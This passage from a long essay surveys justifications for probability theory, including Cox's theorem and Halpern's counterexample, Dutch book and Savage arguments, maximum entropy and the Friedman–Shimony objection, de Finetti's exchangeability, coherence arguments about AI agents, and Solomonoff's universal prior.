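The most serious gap is in the associativity equation. Jaynes solves it as if it held for all x, y and z. But his argument for it only covers values that the robot's beliefs take along a single chain of propositions, and a robot that reasons about a small world has few such chains. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in a 1996 conference paper that this can be fatal. The full version, Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, uses a world with twelve possible states in four groups:

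| Group | Weights of its three states | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 10¹⁸ |

Belief in one set of states given another is a ratio of weights, as in ordinary probability, except that when the given set contains all of group 4, Halpern shifts a tiny weight δ from that group's first state to its second.

In group 1, the first state has belief 3/5 given the first two, the first two have belief 5/11 given all three, and the first has belief 3/11 given all three, so F(3/5, 5/11) must be 3/11. Similarly, group 2 gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19, group 3 gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, and group 4 gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 therefore gives 3/19 if we start with the first pair, but (3 − δ)/19 if we start with the last pair. No associative F fits these beliefs, and no change of scale turns them into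 probabilities. Yet Halpern proves that a smooth, increasing F fits them. The conflict never arises within this example because no single chain of sets has all three values.

The usual repair is to assume density, meaning that for any three values, some chain of propositions has plausibilities as close to them as one likes. A finite world can't satisfy this. Halpern mentions that density becomes more natural if one adds an endless supply of fair coins to the world, or if one requires the same F to work for every subject at once, so that the chains can come from any subject. Van Horn defends density on similar grounds, arguing that a logic for all subjects should handle three unrelated propositions with any plausibilities. That seems reasonable for an ideal reasoner, who can always think about more coins, but it excludes any mind with only finitely many grades of belief, including every real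 computer.

Halpern first believed that Cox had overlooked the problem. He took this back in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, because Cox does assume at one point in the 1946 paper that the equation holds for all values. This is still a strong assumption. Halpern didn't think any of this was a reason to give up probability, which has many other justifications.

### A theorem that also fixes the numbers

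Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does without the functional equations, and needs neither real numbers nor density. He considers the plausibility of a statement A given a premise X and makes four requirements:

1. Replacing A or X with a logical equivalent changes nothing.
2. Defining a new symbol changes nothing for statements that don't use it.
3. Adding information about unrelated matters changes nothing.
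4. If X guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

He proves that the plausibility must then be equivalent to the fraction of the cases satisfying X in which A is also true, where a case is one way of making each basic statement true or false. For example, if X is "a or b", three of the four cases satisfy it and a is true in two of them, so the probability of a is 2/3.

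This fixes the probabilities as well as the rules for combining them, while Cox's theorem provides only the rules. But before stating his four requirements, Van Horn assumes that the plausibility of a proposition A given information X depends only on A and X. Two ticket owners who know the same facts and still disagree violate this condition. Followers of de Finetti dispute this assumption, so the theorem can't persuade them.

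The result also depends heavily on the premise. If X contains nothing about how the tosses of a coin are related, every sequence counts as one case, and after a thousand heads the probability of another is still 1/2. Carnap had rejected this way of counting because it makes learning from experience impossible. Van Horn, following Jaynes, answers that people who expect to learn from the tosses have more information than that and should put it in the premise. They can represent a coin that lands heads three times in four by giving each toss four hidden states, three of which produce heads, and an unknown bias by adding further hidden variables. But they have to choose which hidden variables to include, and people who choose differently will get different probabilities. Van Horn leaves open whether all background information can take this form.

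### Whether probability extends logic

Jaynes described probability theory as "extended logic". David Chapman, who had worked on AI, objects in Meaningness' *Probability theory does not extend logic* that probability theory extends only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional logic doesn't represent the internal structure of statements. It can't derive "Socrates is mortal" from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", because it can't represent that two of these statements are about Socrates. By "logic", mathematicians normally mean predicate logic, which has variables and the phrases "for all" and "there exists", and can therefore describe relationships between things.

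Chapman's example is the claim that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father and 99% probable that Harold is, and that Arthur and Harold are 99% likely to be different animals. The general claim should then become less credible, but Chapman says probability theory doesn't cover reasoning from particular cases to a generalisation.

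Chapman overstates this. If all three probabilities hold on the total evidence, the three statements are all true with a probability of at least 97%. Together they contradict the general claim, so its probability is at most 3%. But recognizing the contradiction requires predicate logic, and Chapman's better point is that people credit probability theory with results they got by using logic.

Van Horn granted the main objection in his reply. He said he had thought it too obvious to mention that probability theory doesn't extend predicate logic. He also said that Jaynes, who wasn't versed in mathematical logic, had failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, people use predicate logic to build models of the world, and probability theory to reason about which model is right.

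The dispute came up again when Van Horn announced his theorem in the LessWrong post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*. One commenter pointed out that for ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white, a prior over the roughly one million possible worlds is all anyone needs, and "all ravens are black" is just a conjunction of statements about each raven. Others answered that this only works for small, finite cases. They were right that it doesn't settle the general question, and this is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants credences about mathematics, where many statements begin with "for every number".

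### The Dutch book argument

De Finetti's argument is much shorter, and it already appeared in the example of the unknown coin. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return $1, and so lose 20 cents whatever happens. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, they would sell both tickets for 80 cents and have to pay out $1. A set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

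The betting argument for the product rule uses three bets. Let a person's credence in A given B be their fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if both are true and is refunded if B is false. Suppose their credences are 0.5 in B, 0.4 in A given B, and 0.3 in "A and B", where the product rule requires 0.2. They buy a $1 ticket on "A and B" from a bookmaker for 30 cents. They then sell the bookmaker a second ticket for 20 cents, which pays 40 cents if B is true, and the refundable ticket for 40 cents. They have taken in 60 cents and paid 30, so they start 30 cents ahead. If B is false, they refund 40 cents and end up 10 cents poorer. If B is true, they pay 40 cents on the second ticket and lose the same amount. If A is true as well, the $1 they win on the first ticket covers the $1 they owe on the third, so they still lose 10 cents.

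The argument would be useless if coherent people could also be made to lose for certain. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that if a person's credences are coherent, no finite set of bets at the prices those credences set guarantees a loss. Each bet has an expected gain of zero according to the person's credences, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain.

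One objection is that people can decline to bet. Somebody might buy a ticket at 40 cents or less, sell it at 60 cents or more, and do nothing in between. They have no single price and no single credence, but that alone doesn't let anyone make a Dutch book against them. The argument also assumes that a person who accepts each bet separately will accept them all together. Anyone offered the two tickets at once can see that $1.20 is too much to pay for $1. Assuming that the fair price of the pair is the sum of the separate prices is very close to assuming the addition rule.

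Betting arguments also need a reason why losing money should count against a belief, because people with incoherent credences lose nothing if they never meet a bookmaker. Ramsey's answer, a good one, was that such a person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered. In the example, they value a guaranteed dollar at $1 when it comes as cash and at $1.20 when it comes as two tickets. On this reading, the lost 20 cents is only a symptom of the inconsistency.

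The argument also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Hosni and Landes report that the mathematician Jeff Paris extended de Finetti's result to many non-classical logics, each with its own version of coherence. In classical logic, a bettor must know which statements contradict each other to avoid every sure loss, which again amounts to logical omniscience. MIRI's researchers later weakened the sure-loss test for this reason.

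### Savage's axioms

Savage assumed neither prices nor credences. He started with a person choosing between acts, each of which leads to some consequence in every possible state of the world. His main axioms are these:

- The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen, only their consequences when it does happen affect the ranking. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
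- The person's preferences between consequences are the same whichever event brings them about.
- Which of two events the person would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The person can divide the world into events so improbable that changing what happens in any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

Savage derives a person's credences from their choices between bets. Suppose the person can choose to win a prize either if it rains tomorrow or if a coin lands heads, and picks rain. Savage concludes that rain is more probable than heads for this person. The axioms ensure that such comparisons are consistent, and the axiom about improbable events lets us convert them into numbers. For example, the person can divide the world into 1,024 events that they consider equally probable, and find that they prefer betting on rain to betting on any 700 of these events, but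 not to betting on any 701. Their credence in rain is then between 700/1,024 and 701/1,024, and a finer division narrows this range.

Every act is now a lottery with known odds, and utilities follow much as they did for Ramsey.

The improbable events play the same role as density does in Cox's theorem. Both assumptions require enough events to measure any degree of belief, and Halpern compares his extra coins to a similar assumption of Savage's. The requirement that people rank any two acts is harder to defend, because many people have no settled preference between, say, two different careers. The theorem gives each person who satisfies the axioms a unique set of credences but doesn't otherwise restrict what those credences are.

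### Predicting how machines will behave

Cox, de Finetti and Savage were setting standards for reasoning, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this kind of argument to predict how AI systems would behave. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that self-improving AI systems will tend to become expected utility maximisers. If a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each exchange it prefers, a trader can repeat the cycle of exchanges until the machine runs out of money. Omohundro thought that evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals commonly face, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite its own program has a reason to remove them in advance.

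This appealed to people worried about AI because it let them make claims about machines that nobody had built. But such claims need assumptions beyond those of the theorems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that one cannot predict anything about an agent's behaviour just from the assumption that it maximises expected utility. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of the world that its twitching produces and 0 to every other history. To make a useful prediction, one has to also assume that the machine's utility function is defined over something like money or resources.

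The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in 2023 and denied that there are any "coherence theorems" in the usual sense, meaning theorems which show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy it considers worse than another available one. Savage's theorem and others like it assume that the agent can rank any two options. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between either of them and B. It might exchange A for B, then B for A−, and end up worse off. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this loss, without ever completing its preferences, by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

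John Wentworth and David Lorell replied, also in 2023, that such an agent can often do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to filling some of the gaps in its preferences. That gives designers a reason to expect more complete preferences in some circumstances, but it is not the claim Omohundro needed. Thornley seems right about what the theorems prove. Whether training or self-modification would fill the gaps in a particular machine depends on how that machine works.

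### Extending probability to mathematics

Other researchers used the justifications to decide what kind of theory to build. In *Foundations of Probability*, a LessWrong post, Manfred (2014) considers a robot that must bet on the last digit of a prime number far too large to compute. It seems natural to give 1, 3, 7 and 9 equal probabilities. Manfred reviews the Dutch book argument, Savage's theorem, Cox's theorem and the standard mathematical axioms of probability, and concludes that the robot should assign probabilities to mathematical statements too. Manfred admits that the Dutch book argument starts with an agent that already uses probability-like numbers to make decisions, but replies that any agent that wants to avoid wasting money must act as if it had them, the claim Thornley later disputed.

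Wei Dai objected to Manfred's remark that Savage's axioms only require actions to be consistent in "commonsensical ways". Wei Dai thought this was a common way of overselling such theorems, since nobody can tell whether the axioms apply without studying them in detail. Savage's states of the world have to be independent of what the agent does. The problem of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell two intersections apart, violates this condition because whether the driver is now at the second intersection depends on what they did at the first. Manfred revised the post to state the condition. Wei Dai did not oppose using probabilities for mathematics, but thought researchers could equally well try various methods and see which worked.

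The warning applies at least as strongly to Omohundro's forecast, because software is easy to copy and a program may not know which copy it is.

Manfred's post ends with the problem of finding the actual probabilities, since the arguments it surveys would allow a probability of 0.99999 for heads. Jaynes expected his requirement about equal states of knowledge to determine these probabilities, but a robot can apply it only after somebody has worked out which states of knowledge are equal.

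## Choosing a prior by symmetry, maximum entropy or personal judgement

Manfred took up that problem in the next post of the same 2014 series, *Putting in the Numbers*. The post adds to the rules of probability a requirement that the robot use the information it has without making up any more. In the simplest cases, this gives the rule that Jaynes applied to the unknown coin, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes about which the robot has the same information.

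Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. It requires a list of possibilities, and the case of life around Sirius showed that the resulting probabilities depend on how the list is drawn up. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, defends the objective view but admits that this difficulty was the main reason philosophers abandoned it.

### Maximum entropy

Symmetry alone gives no answer when the robot's information treats the possibilities differently. Manfred's example is a four-sided die, numbered 1 to 4, whose average roll is 3. Many sets of probabilities have that average. To find the one with maximum entropy, the robot has to maximise

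H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

subject to Σ pₖ = 1 and Σ k·pₖ = 3. Lagrange's method gives each constraint a multiplier, here α and λ, adds the constraints to H, and sets the derivative with respect to each pₖ to zero:

−log pₖ − 1 + α + λk = 0

This makes log pₖ linear in k, so pₖ = C·rᵏ, where C is a constant and r = e^λ. Each face is r times as probable as the one before. The average is 3 only if r³ − r − 2 = 0, which gives r ≈ 1.52 and probabilities of about 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42.

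Manfred had expected a straight line, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which also averages 3. Its entropy is 1.846 bits, against 1.852 for the maximum entropy probabilities. In 1968, Jaynes used a counting argument to show why a robot should care about such a small difference. Among all sequences of M rolls with the right average, the frequencies that occur in the most sequences are the ones with the highest entropy, H. Their advantage over frequencies with entropy H′ grows roughly as exp(M(H − H′)), with entropies in natural logarithms. In 1,000 rolls of this die, the maximum entropy frequencies can occur in more than fifty times as many ways as the straight-line ones.

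A real die may not behave this way. Jaynes claimed only that the prediction is overwhelmingly likely to succeed if the robot's information includes every constraint that affects the rolls. If the prediction keeps failing, some constraint is missing. His example was the physicist Willard Gibbs's method for predicting the properties of matter, which was essentially maximum entropy. By 1900 physicists knew that real systems always had less entropy than the method predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, so the failure was an early clue to quantum theory.

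*Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II* (Landes, 2015) presents another argument for the rule, a theorem of Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská. They set six requirements for any method of turning constraints into probabilities. For example, the result should not change if the possibilities are renamed, if the robot receives information about unrelated matters, or if it learns something it already believes. If the constraints allow a closed and convex set of probabilities, only maximum entropy meets all six requirements.

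One reader of Manfred's post thought the robot violated the last of these. Before the robot knows the average, it gives each face a probability of 1/4, which implies an average of 2.5. The reader objected that if someone then confirmed this average, the robot would switch to an exponential curve. It would, but r is 1 for that average, so the curve is flat and each face keeps its probability of 1/4.

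### The dispute over the three-sided die

Another commenter asked why the robot needed a special rule when it could condition instead. It could treat a range of possible biases for the die as equally probable, discard those with the wrong average, and average the rest.

The commenter worked this out for a die with three faces and an average of 2.5. The biases with that average form a line segment from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 0, 3/4), and its midpoint is (0.125, 0.25, 0.625). Maximum entropy instead gives about (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). The difference isn't due to rounding, because the maximum entropy probabilities must form a geometric sequence and the midpoint's don't.

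Manfred replied that the two methods start from different information. The commenter assumed that the die has physical weights and counted each possible set of weights as a separate possibility. If the robot applies maximum entropy to that list, it spreads its probability evenly along the same line and gets the commenter's answer. The robot in the post knows nothing about weights. Its answer fits a different procedure, in which somebody performs a thousand experiments that the robot knows equally little about and throws the batch away unless the average is very close to 2.5. Manfred conceded that real dice have weights, so calling the unknown number a roll of a die had been misleading.

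This explains the difference between the two answers, but the robot still has to decide whether its possibilities are faces or sets of weights. It can't use symmetry or maximum entropy to decide, because both require a list of possibilities to begin with.

### Friedman and Shimony's objection

The discussion then arrived at an objection that Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had published in 1971. The question was what probabilities Manfred's robot gives to the die's possible biases before it learns the average. Manfred answered that it puts all its probability on (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A commenter protested that this means being absolutely certain that the die is fair. Manfred replied that "even" described the robot's information, not the die.

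The distinction matters after the first roll. Before it, a person who is certain that the die is fair gives each face a probability of 1/3, and so does a person who is certain that it always lands on the same face but has no idea which. If the die lands on 1, the first person still gives each face 1/3 on the next roll, while the second is certain of another 1.

Friedman and Shimony proved that Manfred had no other answer available. A robot that conditions must have a present credence equal to the average of the credences it might have after some piece of news, weighted by how probable it thinks each version of the news is. Suppose it now gives each face of the three-sided die 1/3, and would respond to news of the average by maximising entropy. Its new credence in the middle face would be

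1 / (1/r + 1 + r)

which is 1/3 when r = 1 and smaller for every other r. Numbers that never exceed 1/3 can average 1/3 only if they are practically always 1/3. The robot must therefore give probability 1, in advance, to the news that the average is 2. Yu (2025) gives the corresponding proof for a six-sided die in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*.

Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, called this "a difficulty verging on inconsistency". Tribus and Motroni's *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* had maintained that the result demonstrates consistency with Bayes's theorem. It does, but it also implies that a robot that supposedly knows nothing about the die is certain of its average.

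Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, blames a confusion between two kinds of ignorance. Someone may know that a die's average is the relevant fact without knowing the value of that average, or may know nothing about the die. In the first case it makes sense to average over the possible values, which makes the middle face less probable than the others. In the second case it doesn't, because the choice of what to average brings in information. If we relabel the faces so that a different one is in the middle, the same procedure makes that face less probable instead. This is a good reason for an ignorant robot not to average over unknown means, but it doesn't tell us what it should have expected to hear.

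Yu's defence starts from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's 1985 proposal for deriving maximum entropy from conditioning. The robot considers all sequences of N rolls equally probable, keeps those with the reported average, and lets N grow. Almost all long sequences have an average close to the middle value, which explains the near-certainty. The other sequences have probability zero in the limit, but they remain possible, so the robot can still use them if the reported average is far from the middle. Yu adds that before a robot can condition on an average, somebody has to enlarge its set of possibilities to include "the average is 2.5", and that every way of doing this fixes some credences about what the average will be. The commenter's even spread over biases is another way of doing it, so if fixing such credences is a fault, all these methods share it.

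Yu is right that every method has such commitments, but some are much worse than others. Giving all sequences equal probability prevents learning, as it did in Van Horn's theorem, so a thousand rolls that average 2.9 do not change the robot's prediction for the next roll. The robot would believe a report of the average but ignore the rolls that the report might have come from. Caticha also warns against trying to repair this by treating the average of the observed rolls as the known mean, since the two can differ a lot in a small sample. The robot could equally use the average square or the average cube of the rolls, and without further knowledge it has no reason to prefer any of the three.

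### Length, area and volume

Suppose a robot knows only that the side of a cube is between 1 and 2 centimetres. If every length is equally probable, the chance that the side is at most 1.5 centimetres is 0.5. But this is equivalent to knowing only that the volume is between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres. A side of 1.5 centimetres gives a volume of 3.375 cubic centimetres, so if every volume is equally probable, the chance is 2.375/7, or about 0.34. If every surface area is equally probable, it is about 0.42.

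Maximum entropy does not help here, because for a continuous quantity it gives an even spread over whichever variable the robot started with. Jaynes acknowledged this in 1968 and proposed another method, transformation groups. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) applies this method to a famous puzzle and recommends being indifferent between problems instead of between events. Anything the problem statement leaves out, such as the units of measurement, should make no difference to the answer.

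Suppose that changing the units multiplies every size x by a and leaves the robot with the same problem. Then the density f that the robot assigns must satisfy f(x) = a·f(ax) for every a, and the only solution is a density proportional to 1/x. This spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the size. If the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres, the chance that it is at most 1.5 becomes log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.585. Volume gives the same answer, because cubing a number only triples its logarithm. However, these limits depend on the units, so the robot has to choose its density as if it did not know them, and then apply them.

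The puzzle in the 1973 paper comes from Joseph Bertrand. A long straw is tossed at random onto a circle, and the problem is to find the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/2 if all distances of the straw from the centre are equally probable, 1/3 if all the angles at which it crosses the circle are, and 1/4 if all positions of that part's midpoint are. Jaynes noted that the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position. Straws that cross a slightly smaller circle inside the first also cross the first, but if their angles are evenly spread on one circle, they aren't on the other, which rules out 1/3. Moving the circle a little rules out 1/4 in the same way, leaving 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then threw broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the results of 128 successful tosses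 closely fitted the predicted lengths.

The experiment worked because nobody throws straws precisely enough to favour one spot over another a few inches away. Jaynes admitted that a precise machine could produce any distribution of lengths. According to *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), the method can't remove the ambiguity in the principle of indifference, and someone still has to specify how the line is selected. That seems right, because Jaynes replaced "at random" with a person tossing straws, which added much of the information that the original problem lacked.

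Jaynes also identified a problem he could not solve. Given that a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, the problem is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves too much unstated for any answer to be independent of all the missing details. Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, claim to resolve it by adding Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many collections of numbers. But the puzzle was what to believe without facts about the world such as Benford's law.

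### De Finetti's alternative

De Finetti started from the common judgement that the order of repeated observations doesn't matter, rather than looking for a correct prior. For example, a person may think that heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads, and that reordering a sequence of tosses of any length doesn't change its probability. The tosses are then exchangeable for that person.

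De Finetti proved that if the tosses are exchangeable and could continue forever, the person's probability for any particular sequence with h heads and t tails must have the form

∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ)

where μ is a single probability distribution over numbers θ from 0 to 1. The person therefore reasons exactly as if the coin had an unknown bias θ, with μ as the prior for it. They need not believe that any such bias exists. De Finetti could thus explain what statisticians were doing when they estimated an "unknown probability" without accepting that there are probabilities in the world.

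The condition about continuing forever is necessary. Suppose someone draws both balls from a bag with one red and one black ball. The order doesn't matter, but two reds are impossible, and a bias could only rule out two reds by ruling out red altogether.

The theorem leaves μ open. A convenient family is the beta distributions, Beta(a, b), with a density proportional to θ^(a−1)·(1−θ)^(b−1). After h heads in n tosses, they give the next head a probability of

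(a + h) / (a + b + n)

so a and b work like heads and tails that the person has already seen. Beta(1, 1) spreads evenly over all biases, while Beta(20, 20) concentrates near one half.

| Evidence | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.54 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.692 |

De Finetti would accept either column. Most people would want something like the second for a new coin from a bank and something like the first for a bent bottle cap. Jaynes would say that they have different information about coins and bottle caps and should write it down. De Finetti would not object to that, but he would deny that the information always determines a choice of 20 over 15.

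The theorem also extends to dice, and it clarifies the argument in the comments on Manfred's post. Manfred's prior and the commenter's both make the rolls exchangeable. Manfred's μ puts all its weight on the fair die, while the commenter's spreads it evenly over the possible biases. De Finetti would allow both, but only the commenter's robot can learn from the rolls.

### Later defences of both views

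*Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson 2023) defends a version of objective Bayesianism that requires credences to obey the rules of probability, agree with whatever empirical probabilities the evidence establishes, and otherwise be as even as possible. If an experiment has four outcomes and one has an empirical probability of 0.1, each of the others gets a credence of 0.3. Jaynes would not have accepted the second requirement as it stands, since he did not believe in empirical probabilities.

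Williamson argues for evenness by considering losses. Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If they know only that the true probabilities belong to some suitable set, the forecast with the highest entropy in that set has the smallest worst-case expected penalty. For the three-sided die with an average of 2.5, the maximum entropy forecast has an expected penalty of 0.901, using natural logarithms, for every bias that has this average. The commenter's forecast has an expected penalty between 0.872 and 0.928, depending on the bias. Its worst case is higher than 0.901, but its average over the line of biases is very slightly lower, at 0.900. Maximum entropy suits someone who wants to limit the worst case, while the commenter's method suits someone who has a prior over the biases and trusts it. Williamson gives a reason to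 be cautious, but de Finetti could reply that caution is a matter of taste.

In Williamson's account, credences also depend on the reasoner's language, because he ties the list of possibilities to it. He argues that this is fairly harmless, since languages evolve to represent the world efficiently and so contain implicit evidence about it. His argument is plausible for English, but much less so for a notation that a programmer has just invented for a robot.

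Learning also requires judgement in Williamson's theory. After a run of tosses, the reasoner works out an interval for the coin's empirical probability of heads, say from 0.7 to 0.8, and then takes the value closest to 0.5, which is 0.7. The interval's width depends on how much confidence the reasoner demands. Objectivists also disagree about general laws. With no evidence, Williamson's method gives zero probability to the claim that everything has some property, but Franklin considers a prior of zero for laws a plain mistake.

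Williamson objects that the subjective view provides no grounds for choosing one prior over another. A subjectivist could instead report the whole range of answers that the permitted priors give, but that range is often everything from 0 to 1. Franklin argues that subjectivists are secretly objectivists. They advise people to keep an open mind, but a nonzero prior is not enough for that, because it can be so small that no evidence anyone could collect would make the hypothesis credible. To learn anything, people must give every reasonable hypothesis a substantial prior, which requires a standard of what is reasonable. Subjectivists can answer that this is advice for people who want to learn, and that very different priors, such as Beta(1, 1) and Beta(20, 20), are consistent with it.

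De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, defends a more radical position, that no coherent credence about the unobserved is more justified than any other. De Canson knew of no philosopher who had defended this in print, and observes that even Ramsey and de Finetti shied away from it. Most Bayesians follow Ramsey and judge whether a credence is justified by how well a person will do by holding it. De Canson asks instead whether the person's means of inquiry support it, and concludes that however much bread has nourished us in the past, this cannot justify confidence that the next loaf will. The position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone choose a prior for a purpose. De Canson accepts that the usual arguments against radical subjectivism are good if we judge credences by their consequences, and the designer of a robot has to judge them that way.

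### Writing down a robot's prior

Manfred, like Jaynes, preferred to think about robots because a robot, unlike a person, has no judgement to use until someone writes it down. A designer can install only what they can specify unambiguously, so they can't rely on intuition, even for a coin, where one half seems so obvious that people treat the intuition as part of the method. Coherence helps the designer very little, because it permits so many priors.

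A subjectivist would answer that the designer has judgement even if the robot doesn't, and would start by asking the designer whether the order of the tosses matters and, if not, how far seven heads in ten should move the robot's prediction. If the designer says to about 0.54, then Beta(20, 20) will do. They can also try several priors, and if the robot makes the same decisions with all of them, the choice doesn't matter much. The subjectivist can add that an objectivist designer needs the same interview, because someone must decide whether the possibilities are faces or weights, whether to measure the cube by its side or its volume, and whether one toss is evidence about the next.

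For coins and dice this is a good answer, and the objective methods mostly save work once somebody has made those decisions. It is much less helpful for a robot that is supposed to reason about everything, because the robot will need credences in hypotheses that its designer has never thought of, and no interview can uncover opinions that the designer doesn't have. Jaynes's methods don't help either, because they also need the list of possibilities first. The designer needs a rule that covers every hypothesis the robot could represent. The universal prior was meant to provide one by giving more weight to data that shorter programs produce.

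## Choosing a prior by simplicity

Ray Solomonoff, who had studied at the University of Chicago while Rudolf Carnap taught there, published such a rule in 1964. Carnap assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal language by using symmetries among the states of affairs it can describe. *why solomonoff* traces Solomonoff's theory to this work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the rules of inductive reasoning in Carnap's system belong to a linguistic framework, as the rules of deduction do. A different framework can therefore give different probabilities. Solomonoff replaced the formal language with a programming language, so the possibilities include every hypothesis that a computer could use to make predictions, even those nobody has thought of.

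### Weighting programs by length

Solomonoff's reasoner sees a string of bits, such as 0000000000, and has to say how probable it is that the next bit is 1. It considers every program that would make a certain universal computer, one that can run any program, print a string beginning with those bits. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is

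M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add bits to the end of another program on the list. This is the universal prior, and predicting with it is Solomonoff induction.

Suppose a 10-bit program prints zeros forever, and a 15-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones. Both fit the string above. If no other program did, the odds that the next bit is 0 would be 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1.

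The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of something is the length of the shortest program for it. One can also define the prior as a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses, such as that a coin has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, where each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)). Marcus Hutter, the best-known advocate of this prior, explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

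In the second form, M is a sum that has 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) as one of its terms, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

for every string x and every hypothesis ν. This property is called dominance, and it limits how many mistakes the reasoner can make. Suppose that the shortest program for the true sequence has 1,000 bits. M then gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). That probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each correct bit in turn. Whenever M gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the product falls by at least half, and this can happen at most 1,000 times even if the sequence never ends.

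For a random process μ, Hutter measures the error at each step by

h = Σ (√M(a) − √μ(a))²

where a runs over the possible next symbols and both probabilities take account of everything seen so far. The total expected error, over all time, is at most K(μ) × ln 2, up to a constant. The only condition is that some program can compute μ.

No computer can calculate M, because some programs run forever without printing anything more and no general method can identify them all. In a critique of Carnap published in 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had found that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short version of the argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns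 this sequence.

### Hutter's case for an objective prior

Hutter called Solomonoff's proposal a "rigorous, essentially unique, formal, and universal" solution to the problem of choosing hypotheses and a prior. He accepted that symmetry and maximum entropy can provide good priors for small sets of possibilities, but thought they usually fail for large ones. Solomonoff's universal prior doesn't require a list of symmetries, and Hutter argued that it also avoids several difficulties with those methods.

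A uniform prior over the side length of a cube conflicts with a uniform prior over its volume. A short program converts side lengths to volumes, so switching between them changes the universal prior's weights by no more than a constant factor.

The universal prior also allows a reasoner to learn general laws. If someone starts with an even spread over the proportion of ravens that are black, then after seeing n ravens out of N, all black, their probability that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After a thousand black ravens out of a million, that is only about 0.1%. The universal prior gives the law that all ravens are black a positive weight from the start, because a very short program prints "black" forever, and the reasoner soon becomes confident of it. However, the probability of an exception at the nth observation is roughly 2^(−K(n)), so the reasoner is more wary of observation number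 1,048,576 (2²⁰), which has a short description, than of most numbers near it. Hutter admitted that this looks strange, but pointed out that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

Theories that people invent after seeing the evidence cause no special difficulty either. A theory's weight depends on its length, not on when someone thought of it, and copying the evidence into a theory makes it longer and so lowers its weight.

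MIRI's researchers saw Solomonoff induction as a model of what a solution should look like. Soares and Fallenstein credited Solomonoff with answering three questions in a simplified setting: which worlds a reasoner should consider, how to weight them, and how to score the reasoner. They justified the weights by saying that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is generally correct. This is an empirical claim, and it would not persuade the person Yudkowsky had imagined, who expects complicated explanations to succeed. The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* treats the remaining gaps as research questions, such as how to apply the method to experiences that are not strings of symbols.

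### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the universal computer that runs it, called the reference machine. On a different reference machine, the program for ten zeros followed by ones might have 10 bits and the program for endless zeros 15, which would reverse the odds, making them 32 to 1 in favour of a 1 after the ten zeros.

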